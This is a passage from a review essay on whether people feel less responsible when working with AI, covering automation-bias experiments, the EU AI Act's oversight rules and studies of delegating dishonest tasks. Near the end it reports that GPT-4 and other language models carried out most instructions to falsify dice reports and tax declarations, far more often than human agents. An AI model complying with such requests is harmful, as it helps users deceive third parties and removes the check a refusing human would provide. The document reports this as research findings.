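Participants took more of the responsibility for failures themselves when their teammate was an AI. They did so even though people tend to blame others for failures (self-serving bias) and an AI would be an easy target for blame, since many people already distrust it and it has no reputation to defend. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, since it works within limits that humans have set. In the second study, where participants judged an employee rather than themselves, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the researchers measured these perceptions without varying them,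 so participants may have decided first that the employee was responsible and then described him as autonomous to match.

The results from the bank and the military academy are compatible. Perhaps any teammate makes people feel less responsible than they would alone, and a human teammate has a bigger effect than an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues had no group that worked alone, so they could not test this. Their slider also forced people to divide all the responsibility between two parties. Someone who blamed the bank or the software company could not say so, and may have moved the slider towards the AI instead. Participants also risked nothing by accepting blame for an imaginary loan, whereas a real loan officer might lose her job.

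Other studies have found signs that people do shift responsibility to AI. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) gave 48 people stories about an analyst working with an AI. Those who believed more strongly that automation is flawless blamed the analyst less and the AI more. But they were judging somebody else, so they had nothing to gain from blaming the AI. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. That would fit self-serving attribution, but people may also have involved the AI first and then found it comfortable to hold it responsible.

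### Ratings and time estimates

Most of this evidence depends on what people understand by "responsible". Someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may mean only that it caused the crash, just as one might say that ice was responsible for a car accident. Faas and colleagues take such answers as a sign that people treated the AI as a moral agent, but the wording is too ambiguous to establish this. They also asked separately about causing the crash and deserving blame, and the companion report, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), lists further questions about moral condemnation and punishing the system's provider. Answers to these questions would be better evidence of whom people blamed, but the main finding comes from responses to a single statement.

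Ratings can also predict conduct poorly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for operating the vehicle. But their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

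Because people may give the answer they think they should, psychologists also use indirect measures. The most common one relies on judgments of time. When people press a button and something happens a moment later, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than the same gap between two events they only watch. This effect is called temporal or intentional binding, and many researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants can't easily guess which estimate would make them look responsible.

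*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used both kinds of measure in a simple game. A circle grew on the screen, and players had to press a key to stop it. They lost fewer points if they waited longer, but they lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. Sometimes they played alone. At other times they had an artificial partner called Bobby, in fact a simple program, which could also stop the circle. In a third version they watched the circle stop by itself.

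A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour up to a second later. Players held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The table gives the averages for the 123 people in the first experiment, leaving out rounds in which Bobby or nobody stopped the circle.

| | Rated control | Estimated gap, as a share of the real one |
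|---|---|---|
| Watching the circle stop | 32 | 110% |
| Stopping it alone | 69 | 98% |
| Stopping it when Bobby could also act | 63 | 91% |

With Bobby, people said they had less control, but their time estimates implied a stronger sense of agency. A second experiment with 102 people had the same pattern. Ratings of control were 72 without Bobby, 70 when he only watched and 62 when he could act, so an artificial partner's presence alone did not explain the drop to 62. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect a conscious judgment about responsibility, and the time estimates a more automatic link between an action and its effect. They also point out that players with a partner could have let him stop the circle, so stopping it themselves was more of a choice.

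Alternatively, the time estimates may not measure agency very well. Other psychologists have found binding between causally connected events that nobody intended, and after involuntary movements. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) found that under some conditions binding became weaker as people learned when to act, although one might expect them to feel more in control as they improved. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding matched the sense of agency when two people moved together but not when a person moved with a computer, which is a serious problem for using binding to study AI.

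Even a perfect measure of this automatic feeling would be a poor guide to responsibility. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports two studies in which people had no automatic sense of agency over the results of commands they gave to a computer. Earlier researchers found much the same when people instructed each other. An officer who orders a soldier to fire may therefore lack the feeling too, but we would still hold the officer responsible.

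The ratings have a similar weakness. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, people rated their control at 32 out of 100 even when they were only watching and had none. This makes it hard to say what a fall of five or ten points means.

### Lost control or abdication

The people with one button may have been right to feel less responsible, because they had less control over the drone and responsibility depends partly on control. It would be unfair to accuse them of giving up a decision that the AI had already made.

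An older study suggests that people can be good judges of how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated a person's share of a decision from this formula:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice, Y is the system's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's classification. The result is 1 if the person's choices are independent of the system's classifications, and 0 if the classifications fully predict them. Suppose a loan officer and a scoring system each approve half of all applications. If they agree on 90% of the approvals and 90% of the refusals, her share is 0.47. If they agree on 99% of each, it is 0.08.

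In two laboratory experiments, people sorted items into two categories with help from systems of varying quality. Their ratings of how much they had contributed correlated strongly with their calculated share of the contribution. When the system was much better than they were, they generally contributed little and recognized this. If people judge their contribution this well in other settings, one would expect them to feel less responsible when they have help from a good system.

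But a small contribution does not excuse someone who had a duty to make a larger one. A loan officer who approves every score without opening a file has a share of 0. She could accurately say that she contributed nothing, but that is because she neglected her duty. The formula also gives 0 to an officer who studies every file and reaches the same answer as the system each time, although she makes every decision herself. So people who accurately feel that they contributed little are excused only if somebody else took the control away from them, as happened to the participants with one button.

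To find evidence of abdication, researchers would need to keep people's control and knowledge the same and vary only the involvement of AI. For example, they could give two groups of loan officers the same files, the same time, the same power to decide and the same estimate of each applicant's risk of default. They would tell one group that an AI had produced each estimate and recommended a refusal, and the other that a colleague had. If the first group felt less responsible for their refusals, a loss of control or knowledge could not explain the difference. A third group with no recommendation would show whether advice of any kind has an effect.

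Asking people after a crash whether they were responsible covers only backward-looking responsibility. Researchers would also have to ask officers beforehand whose job it is to decide, see whether they open the files, and listen to how they explain a refusal to the applicant. A slightly lower responsibility rating would not be enough to show moral complacency. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee doctors in Germany said in interviews that support from a language model could make decisions feel easier, but they still agreed that they could not hand their responsibility over to it.

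Salatino and colleagues came closest to such a test, because the officers had the same options and the same time with and without the AI. But the recommendation gave the officers something new to consider, and if they took it into account, their own judgment did contribute a little less. A human adviser might have had the same effect. Le and colleagues avoided this complication because Bobby gave no advice. But a player who did nothing when alone was certain to lose the most points, whereas with Bobby the circle might have stopped anyway. The outcome depended slightly less on the player, so the lower rating could be accurate here too.

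Some evidence suggests that how responsible people feel depends on more than control. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote code with help from an AI. They felt most responsible for how they used the AI, and relied less on its code, when they had a human partner who could see their prompts and its responses. One participant said this visibility created social pressure to be more deliberate. This sense of responsibility is forward-looking, so it is more closely related to moral complacency than blame for a crash is. People also reported feeling less responsible in later tasks than in earlier ones. This is consistent with growing complacency, but they may just have been getting tired.

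What an institution tells people about their responsibility may also affect their decisions. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned doctors in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 doctors. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw the opinion of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could then change the diagnosis. Doctors given no special instructions about responsibility made the right final diagnosis 59% of the time. Those who read that they were fully responsible did about as well, at 60%. Those who read that responsibility was shared equally were right 50% of the time. Their lower accuracy could be due to chance, but their confidence was a much worse guide to whether they were right. Doctors who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI did best, at 72%.

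Liu and Wu did not ask the doctors how responsible they felt, so it is unclear whether the doctors who shared responsibility cared less about getting the answer right. Even if those doctors had said they felt only half responsible, they would simply have believed what the researchers told them. A hospital that told its doctors the same thing would be responsible for the effect.

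## Experiments on following wrong advice

Someone who has stopped treating a decision as hers has little reason to check the machine's answer. If many people are like this, we would expect them to follow wrong advice even when they could easily discover the mistake. Psychologists have studied whether people do this since at least the early 1990s, starting with pilots. In a typical experiment, participants get wrong advice from a machine and have the means to notice the mistake, and the researchers count how many follow the advice anyway.

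### Pilots and checklists

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave flight crews an engine emergency in a simulator. Some crews had a paper checklist and others had electronic ones. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With the paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

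The experiment also compared crews who used a checklist with crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that working from memory, like relying on an automated checklist, discourages crews from gathering information. Some of the error may come from routine, since a pilot running through memorised steps is not trusting a machine too much.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simpler task in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computerised aid that alerted them when a gauge or the map required a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. In six of 100 events, the aid failed to alert them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six events, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

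On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid improved performance overall. Its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

### Prescribing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students in their last two years of study. In each of nine imaginary cases, the students entered a list of medicines for the patient into a simulated prescribing system. Every list included one medicine that would seriously endanger the patient. In three cases the system gave correct alerts, and in three it gave none. In the other three it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

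| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student withheld the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students made these errors even though they could look up any medicine in a standard reference work within the system. The researchers had also told them that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference work when it contradicted an alert. Neither interruptions nor longer cases made a clear difference, although the longer cases may not have been much harder.

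These patients needed the medicine, and a student who withheld it after a warning could have looked it up, though withholding it may look like sensible caution. Missing the dangerous medicine is harder to defend as caution. But the students missed it in about half the cases even without alerts, so their inexperience explains many of the errors.

These figures also give a rough idea of how accurate alerts must be to do more good than harm. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 cases, and incorrect ones added about 86. If both kinds of error matter equally, the system does more good than harm when it is right in more than two-thirds of cases. This assumes that students would check equally often however accurate the system was, but Lyell and colleagues warn that people become worse at catching failures when automation is highly accurate.

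### Pathologists who changed their answers

Experts can make the same kind of error. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, a figure laboratories need because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

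The AI was a real system, and its estimates were highly accurate for only about half of the images. With the AI's help, the experts' average error still fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure.

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of these, they switched from their original side of the threshold to the AI's. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times, or in about 7% of all estimates. The AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average, but more of these switches introduced a mistake than corrected one.

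The 7% figure is hard to interpret. An expert could make this error only if she was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must have been higher. But pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal, and no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who said 24% the first time might have said 26% the second time even without the AI's advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 switches as strong automation bias, in which people follow the machine despite having seen the evidence against it. The experts had seen the images, but they had made their first estimates weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, so they may not have known they were changing their answers.

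Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition, but it seemed to make them worse. Their average error was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Since the errors varied widely and each group had only 19 cases, this difference could be due to chance.

In a later analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far the experts moved towards the AI with this formula:

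Reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Reliance is the change from an expert's initial estimate to their final one, divided by the difference between the AI's estimate and the expert's initial one. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and she settles on 30%, her reliance is 0.5. Reliance averaged 0.51 overall, 0.48 without a countdown and 0.54 with one. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

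Rosbach and colleagues describe this movement as anchoring, or giving too much weight to information one has been shown. But they note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational. The experts also moved towards the AI's inaccurate estimates, though by less, which is better evidence of bias. They could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but not well enough to ignore its errors.

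These figures leave out cases in which the AI agrees with a person's mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that such "false confirmation" could affect 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. A doctor has even less reason to check when the AI agrees with her, so experiments that count only changed answers may understate the problem.

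### Advice from a language model

In medicine, a person may follow an AI because it has been right before. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tested whether people would follow one without that experience. They used a version of the trust game, in which one player can keep some money or pass it to a second player. The researchers multiply any money passed on, and the second player can then share it or keep all of it. The first player therefore gains by passing money to a fair partner and loses it to a selfish one.

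In *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), players got a new partner each round. In one round, the first player received advice, which the researchers presented as coming from either an expert or a generative language model that had analyzed the partner's past choices.

Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI advised them to, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect.

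The advice was not wrong in the way that a false drug alert is, because nobody could know in advance what the partner would do. Schreck and colleagues argue that following it still showed overtrust, because players received advice only once and had no experience suggesting that it was better than their own judgment. Having received good answers from language models elsewhere would be a weak reason to follow the advice here, since the model was working from the partner's record, which the player had already seen and judged. Still, more than half of these sceptical players rejected the AI's advice.

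In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), which used three other games about cooperation and generosity, players preferred human advice to advice from generative AI. They were willing to pay more for human advice and behaved more cooperatively or generously when they received it. The AI label's advantage in the trust game may therefore depend on what people think the task requires. They may expect a computer to be good at predicting a stranger's next move and a person to be better at judging what is fair.

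### Saving effort or trusting too much

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias. One is that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut to save the effort of looking for evidence, and the other is that they trust the machine more than it deserves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between trust, a state of mind, and reliance, a behaviour. People can rely on a system because it saves time, even if they do not especially trust it.

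People might follow wrong advice to save effort or because they trust the machine too much. If they are saving effort, they should make fewer errors when they are shown the contrary evidence, because they no longer have to look for it. If they trust the machine too much, many should still follow it, and its reputation should matter even when checking takes no effort.

Skitka tested the first prediction with a written version of the engine emergency. A computer said that one engine was on fire, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. They had no overall preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar story about a car produced the same result. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments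 had failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and decided to believe the computer.

The students who used the aid in the first experiment also thought it was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They followed its wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, which fits the effort explanation. But the written stories made the choice easy by stating the odds. A doctor seldom knows how often her software and her own judgment are right about patients like the one she is treating.

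The trust game supports the second explanation. The players had already considered their partner's record and reached a conclusion, so they had nothing left to look up. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

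Both explanations are probably right in different situations. In one early study by Skitka's group, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow them when the contrary information was easy to see. In a later study, where people had to look for the information, this belief mattered less and attention mattered more. Some errors fit neither explanation neatly. Lyell and colleagues mention experiments in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed the machine. These people made the effort to look but may not have taken in what they saw.

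A hospital would need to know which explanation applies to its own doctors. If they rarely open the patient's history because doing so takes five clicks, the hospital could display it beside the recommendation. That would not help doctors who read the history and believe the software anyway.

### Algorithm aversion

People also reject good advice from machines. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes, even if it was more accurate than they were. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when people played rock-paper-scissors with help from an algorithm. Players often used its advice too little, particularly if its early predictions had been wrong, and relied on it more if those predictions had been right.

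Several experiments on automation bias also include people who trusted the machine too little. When the AI put a case on the other side of the threshold, the pathologists usually kept to their own judgment, whether or not the AI was right. Some medical students overrode correct alerts about dangerous medicines. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 study of treatment plans, physicians often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4.

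The fact that people sometimes follow wrong advice does not show that they generally obey machines. The same person may follow a system too readily and then, after one embarrassing mistake, ignore it for days. Errors alone also do not establish moral complacency. A doctor who rejects a system's correct diagnosis out of professional pride has made a bad decision, but she has treated the decision as her own.

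People do not always lose trust in an AI after it makes errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants classified images with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate partway through. They reported more trust and less distrust after the decline, although the researchers had expected trust to fall.

### Accountability

If people follow wrong advice because they don't feel accountable for the result, holding them accountable should help, but the evidence is mixed. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would be accountable for aspects of their performance. This made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, checked it more often and made fewer errors.

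Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. The result still fits Kaas's concern better than most results in this field, because it connects how people regard a task with what they do. A manager can tell pilots they are accountable without changing how they regard the task.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had more encouraging results in 2000, when they found that people made fewer errors with automation if the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being held accountable by an experimenter may make little difference to professional pilots, who already expect to answer for mistakes, but it may matter more to people doing an unfamiliar task in a laboratory.

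Timing may matter too, since the doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment did best when they were reminded of their responsibility just as they disagreed with the AI. A reminder then may work by prompting the doctor to look again, even if her sense of responsibility stays the same.

Few experiments on wrong advice ask participants whose decision they thought it was. Skitka asked something similar: whether the computerised aid had allowed the students who used it to "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and the map. Students who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for missing events and around 0.6 for following wrong instructions, which is strong for this kind of research.

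This apparently direct evidence of moral complacency calls for caution. Only 39 students answered the questions, and they answered after the task, when those who had relied on the aid would naturally say so. "Responsibility for the gauges" might also mean only the job of watching them. A driver who uses cruise control hands over the job of keeping a steady speed but can still accept that she must pay a speeding fine. To distinguish the two kinds of responsibility, Skitka would have had to ask the students who they thought should be held accountable for a missed warning.

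The other experiments provide even less information about this. A medical student who withheld a safe medicine may have thought the system was responsible for checking. Or she may have been in a hurry, misread the reference work, or believed she was protecting the patient. Her decision would count as one error whatever the reason.

### Prompts, counter-evidence and warnings

Telling people to check, the simplest way to reduce errors, has worked badly. In another experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, on the cockpit task. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's directions and others that they must, while a third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each direction.

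Neither the word "Verify" nor working in pairs had any effect. Students who knew they could check followed 3.8 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those who had to check followed 3.3, which was not a significant improvement. Training students about the bias reduced the average to 2.6, still more than two in five, but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. A person can doubt a warning on the screen, but when the aid gives no warning, she has nothing specific to doubt and has to keep watching everything.

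General warnings can even do harm. In an experiment by Peters and Scharlau, participants told to remain sceptical and review each piece of the AI's advice critically performed worse than those given neutral instructions. They may have rejected too much good advice, since a warning that a system can be wrong does not show when it is wrong. Peters and Scharlau point out that chatbots carry similar disclaimers.

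Schreck and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of the AI's reasoning increased trust and people still followed wrong suggestions. Explanations give people something to check, but a fluent one can also make a wrong answer more convincing, particularly to someone who takes it as reassurance and does not test it against the case.

Showing people arguments against the AI's answer is more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which, when people's trust in the AI was high, they relied less on wrong advice if they saw a counter-explanation. When their trust was low, supporting explanations made them less likely to reject good advice. Slowing the interaction down also reduced over-reliance but did not stop people from rejecting good advice. To choose which explanation to show, a hospital would need a way to estimate how much a doctor trusts the system at a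 given moment.

The reflection machines and defeaters that Jovchevski and colleagues recommend use similar ideas. A reflection machine might ask a loan officer which facts in the file support a refusal. A defeater might warn him that the system's data includes few applicants with irregular incomes. This warning is more useful than a general disclaimer because it tells him when to be careful, but it depends on the developers knowing about the weakness. For example, if nobody has noticed that a cancer system ignores heart disease, its users won't be warned.

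Another method is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared this and other ways of forcing people to think, and found that these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst. Deciding first also creates a record of what the person thought, so a manager can see when that person changed their mind. The pathology experiment would have been easier to interpret if the experts had made both estimates on the same day and explained each change.

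### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

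As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias helps only a little. Skitka's training is the closest match to what the article asks for, and it reduced one kind of error without affecting the other. Being able to override the system is not enough either. The medical students could override any alert by typing a reason, and the pathologists could enter any number they liked. The article does not require overseers to reach their own view first or set a minimum time for each case, although the experiments give some support to both deciding first and slowing down.

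Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the system is for policing, migration, border control or asylum and the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, but they shared one screen, and the second student also had a page of multiplication problems to do. Two officers who examine a face separately, without knowing each other's answer, may do better. But if both have already seen the computer's match, they may make the same mistake, and each may assume the other will catch it.

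## Experiments on delegating morally costly tasks

People sometimes want a machine to handle a decision they would rather not make themselves. A landlord may like a pricing program because it raises rents without his having to conspire with other landlords, and a manager may prefer not to choose whom to dismiss. Such tasks are morally costly because doing them in person can cause feelings such as guilt or the discomfort of seeing oneself as greedy. Researchers use delegation experiments to test whether people hand these tasks to a machine to avoid those feelings. Someone who does so may fully understand what the machine will do. In experiments on wrong advice, by contrast, errors can come from haste or misplaced trust, and a medical student who follows a wrong drug alert gains nothing from the mistake.

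### Reporting dice rolls through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 experiments, which had more than 8,000 participants according to a summary of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the basic task, people watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

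In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a simple program report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed the program.

| Method of reporting | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Writing rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
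| Choosing training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the second experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 596 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest about as often as people who had been forced to delegate. Dishonest people may have been more likely to choose the machine in this experiment, but that cannot explain the results of the first, in which the researchers assigned people to the methods at random.

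About half of the participants delegated whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had also expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague. Many people used the dial to cheat once they had it, but they did not seek it out for that purpose.

The 15% figure slightly overstates the dial's effect on honesty. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have been classed as honest if everyone had chosen at random. But the choices were not random, since more than a quarter of people chose "maximize profit". The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

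### Vague instructions

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's wish to see themselves as honest. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six knows that she is lying. If she writes a rule that turns twos into sixes, she has to state the lie explicitly. With the dial, she can ask for profit and let the program determine which rolls to change, so she gets the money without asking for a false report.

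This does not explain why honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, from 95% to about 75%, even though they had to specify every false number. The researchers had not anticipated this drop. People may find it easier to write a dishonest rule once than to lie several times in a row, or they may find it easier to be dishonest when something else makes the report.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025). All 788 participants used the dial, but some could preview what the program would report at each setting. If people cheat because they can avoid knowing exactly what the program will do, the preview should have made them more honest. It made no significant difference to honesty, although participants who had the preview did use it, looking at an average of 7.5 settings compared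 with 2.8 for those without it.

Changing the words on the dial worked much better. When the ends were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share of people choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31% to 20%, and the share choosing the honest one rose from 11% to 30%. People apparently did not mind seeing the false reports as long as the reports were not labeled as cheating.

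Some participants may not have thought they were cheating. A researcher who offers a setting called "maximize profit" seems to be allowing people to use it, and Engelmann and colleagues themselves ask what is wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment. Participants who believed they had permission did not think there was a moral cost to avoid. The new labels would have corrected that misunderstanding as well as taking away an excuse.

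Using a machine in this way differs from the complacency Kaas describes, in which people trust an opaque system too much and lose control of its results. The participants in the dice experiments had only just started using the program, so they had no time to develop that kind of trust. Those who knowingly cheated wanted the results it would give them. Its vagueness was also useful to them, whereas an opaque system deprives an oncologist of information she needs, such as how it weighed her patient's heart condition.

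Someone who wants an excuse still expects to be held responsible, if only by her own conscience, whereas a morally complacent person feels no need for an excuse. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. So the experiments show that people cheated more when they delegated through the dial, but not that they felt less responsible for the cheating.

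### Telling a person or a machine to cheat

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a language model. They said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. The experiment produced no evidence that they asked for more cheating from the language model than from the human agent.

Köbis and colleagues then tried a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they intended the machine to declare 82.9% of the income and the human agent 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. So when people could instruct a person and a machine in the same way, they asked for nearly the same thing from both. Much of the danger seems to come from the vagueness of the dial, and an employer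 can be just as vague with an employee by telling him to hit a sales target and not asking how.

Human agents and GPT-4 differed more in how they acted than in the instructions they received. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 42% of human agents followed instructions to cheat fully on the dice task, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus. However, when told to declare no income, human agents and GPT-4 each declared all of it 35% of the time. Most of the other human agents declared only part of it, which GPT-4 seldom did.

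GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also carried out most requests to cheat fully when reporting dice rolls. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction worked best to prevent this, while a general reminder about fairness did much less. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their rates of compliance are a poor guide to current systems. The reason for concern is more lasting, because someone who has a machine falsify her tax return may never have to face what she has asked for, as she would if a human assistant refused.

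### Whether other people blame the delegator

People can also use a machine as an excuse to others. After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply and the company blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can escape blame by delegating to a machine.

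The 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether to use their own answers or delegate to determine whether another participant received extra money. 76 of them could delegate to another person, and the other 73 could delegate to an algorithm that the researchers had made as accurate as the people in the room. The participant whose money was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated what they would do in every case without knowing what the decision-maker had chosen. The table shows the average change in pay.

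| | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, human alternative | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Bad outcome, algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |
| Good outcome, human alternative | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Good outcome, algorithm | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |

The difference between the two columns was statistically significant only for bad outcomes with the algorithm (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

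This is weak evidence. A significant difference in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ from each other. The judges also gave more for delegating to the algorithm both when the outcome was good (32 cents, which could be chance) and when it was bad (44 cents). They may have approved of using the algorithm regardless of the outcome. What the researchers call punishment was, on average, a smaller reward.

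According to the abstract of the 2021 version, decision-makers could "rid themselves of guilt more easily" by delegating to machines. But the judges were the people affected by the decision, and the experiment did not measure how guilty the decision-makers felt. In the journal version, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) wrote instead that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily. Decision-makers did not seem to exploit this. When they could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% when they could delegate to a person, but the difference was not significant. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which made sense if they wanted the other participant to get the money.

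Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish acts equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, though they judged responsibility differently in the two cases. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a lending game in which borrowers were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, because they felt the lender had made little effort. Lenders were nevertheless more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

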